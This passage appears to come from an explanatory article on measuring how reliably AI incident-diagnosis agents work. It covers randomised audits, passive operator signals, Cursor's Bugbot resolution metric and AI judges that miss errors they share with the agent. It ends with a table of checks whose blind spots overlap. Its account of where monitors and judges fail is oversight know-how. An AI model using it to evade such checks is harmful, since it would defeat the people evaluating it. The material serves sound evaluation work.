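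A randomised trial can measure how much an algorithm's advice changes a judge's error rate, even when the error rates with and without the advice are unknown. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases. They found no significant improvement in the judge's error rate. For the algorithm acting alone, they could calculate only a range, because it sometimes recommended releasing people for whom the judge had required cash bail.

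The shop could withhold the agent's report from engineers in a random half of minor incidents and compare the results. This would show whether the report helps engineers. The shop would still need to investigate the cases where the agent and the engineers chose differently to learn how the agent would do alone.

### What operators do without clicking

Mendral is also trying to learn from behaviour it already records, including how long a finding stays open, whether someone reassigns it, and whether anyone edits the proposed action before using it. Alba expects these signals to be noisier than thumbs ratings but expects them to cover every investigation.

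Passive signals that cover every case remove the bias from missing verdicts, but each signal has several possible explanations. A finding may stay open because it is wrong, because it is unimportant or because its owner is away. A team may reassign an incident because the agent attributed it to the wrong service or because a shift ended. Passive signals also miss many of the same errors as unchecked approvals, because an engineer who doesn't check a wrong diagnosis won't edit it.

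Suppose operators leave 80% of correct suggestions unedited and 60% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 74% of the time, the squared correlation between a suggestion being correct and being left unedited is about 4%. Ten thousand edit records would then reduce the number of investigations an audit needs by only about 4%.

Cursor, a programming tool company, already uses a passive signal for Bugbot, its code-review agent. When developers merge a change, an AI checks whether the final code addressed each problem Bugbot reported. Clicking "Resolve conversation" on a comment does not affect this measure, according to *Bugbot 'issues resolved'*, a thread on the company's forum. This avoids counting clicks by people who only want to clear their screens.

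It also depends on the AI's reading of the code. In another thread, *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, Cursor acknowledges that the model sometimes concludes that developers fixed a problem when they hadn't changed the relevant code. Even when the model reads the change correctly, the developer may have followed bad advice. Bugbot now learns from whether developers acted on its reports, so both kinds of mistake could affect its later behaviour.

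### AI judges

An AI judge can grade every report without tiring or needing the operator to respond, but it may be unable to detect an error it would have made itself.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether user feedback helps language models fix errors. They took answers to 500 hard questions, many about programming and mathematics, and made four faulty versions of each, for example by reversing cause and effect. Two language models then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback explaining the problem and once without. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed by 9 percentage points for the stronger model, from 86% to 96%, and by up to 32 points for the weaker one.

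A third model judged the two revisions of each answer. For the stronger model's work, it preferred the version made without feedback 38% of the time and the version made with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Preferring the version made without feedback can be reasonable when both versions fix the error, so the researchers looked separately at cases where only the version made with feedback had fixed it. The judge chose the corrected version in 55% of these cases for the stronger model and 81% for the weaker one. In real users' conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%.

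The figures from real conversations are less reliable. An AI decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human reviewers was only 0.24 by Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. The researchers also had no human verdicts on which revision was better, because people found the long answers too hard to compare.

Judges did worse on problems they couldn't solve themselves. When the stronger model judged the weaker one's revisions, it chose the corrected version 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% for errors it could fix only with feedback. The same may happen with incidents, where a judge that reads the shop agent's report and the logs behind it may blame the deployment for the same reasons the agent did. Newer judges will catch more mistakes, but they will be grading newer agents, whose remaining mistakes will be harder to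 see.

The agreement of 0.81 suggests that AI judges are better used to compare an answer with a known solution, which is easier than working out whether the answer is true. In that test, the AI received an explanation of the inserted error before deciding whether a revision had fixed it. Shan and Ratchford describe a similar use at Datadog, where an AI judge compares the agent's conclusion with a cause that human responders supplied. Google is stricter about the final action, which must match the reference exactly, including the program and version to roll back, so a vague recommendation to "rollback" gets no credit.

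Companies also need to check the judge against people who haven't seen its grades. Resolve AI compared its scoring method with experienced engineers' independent judgements and reports that the method agrees with them more closely than its old one did. It also finds that people who dispute a score often accept it after reading the reasoning. Those scores may well be right, but reading the reasoning may also sway people, so their later agreement is weaker evidence than the independent comparison.

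### Which kinds of evidence can check each other

Two checks are most useful together when they miss different errors. If each independently misses 20% of wrong diagnoses, only 4% get past both. But if the second check misses four out of five of the errors that got past the first, 16% get past both, so adding the second check helps little.

| Pair of checks | What could mislead both | Value of agreement |
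|---|---|---|
| Operator's approval and recovery after the fix | The problem went away by itself | Low |
| First diagnosis and a rerun on the same logs | The agent's habits or a missing log | Low |
| Replay score and customer approval behind the stored cause | The customer accepted a wrong diagnosis | Low |
| AI judge and operator who both read the report | A persuasive but false explanation | Low |
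| Blind human diagnosis and a test that reproduces the failure | A fault in the test or a shared assumption | High |
| Blind human diagnosis and a long record of recurrence after the fix | A change that hid the fault | Fairly high |

The shop's engineer approved the diagnosis because the failures had stopped, so treating the recovery as separate evidence would count the same coincidence twice.

Using a different AI to check an agent's work helps only if it has different information or makes different mistakes. Google keeps the agent that writes code separate from the one that tests or reviews it, so that assumptions don't pass from one to the other. But if both use the same model, they may still share its weaknesses. A second agent that has to find the cause of a problem from the original logs, without seeing the first agent's report, is a better check than one that grades the report.

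A company can get the most independent reference for a replay by planting a fault in a test system, because it knows the cause before any agent or engineer gives an opinion. It can score the result by exact comparison or with an AI judge that has a detailed reference answer. Planted faults may be simpler than real ones, so the company can add real incidents from its random audit, provided it saves all the available logs before deciding which ones matter.
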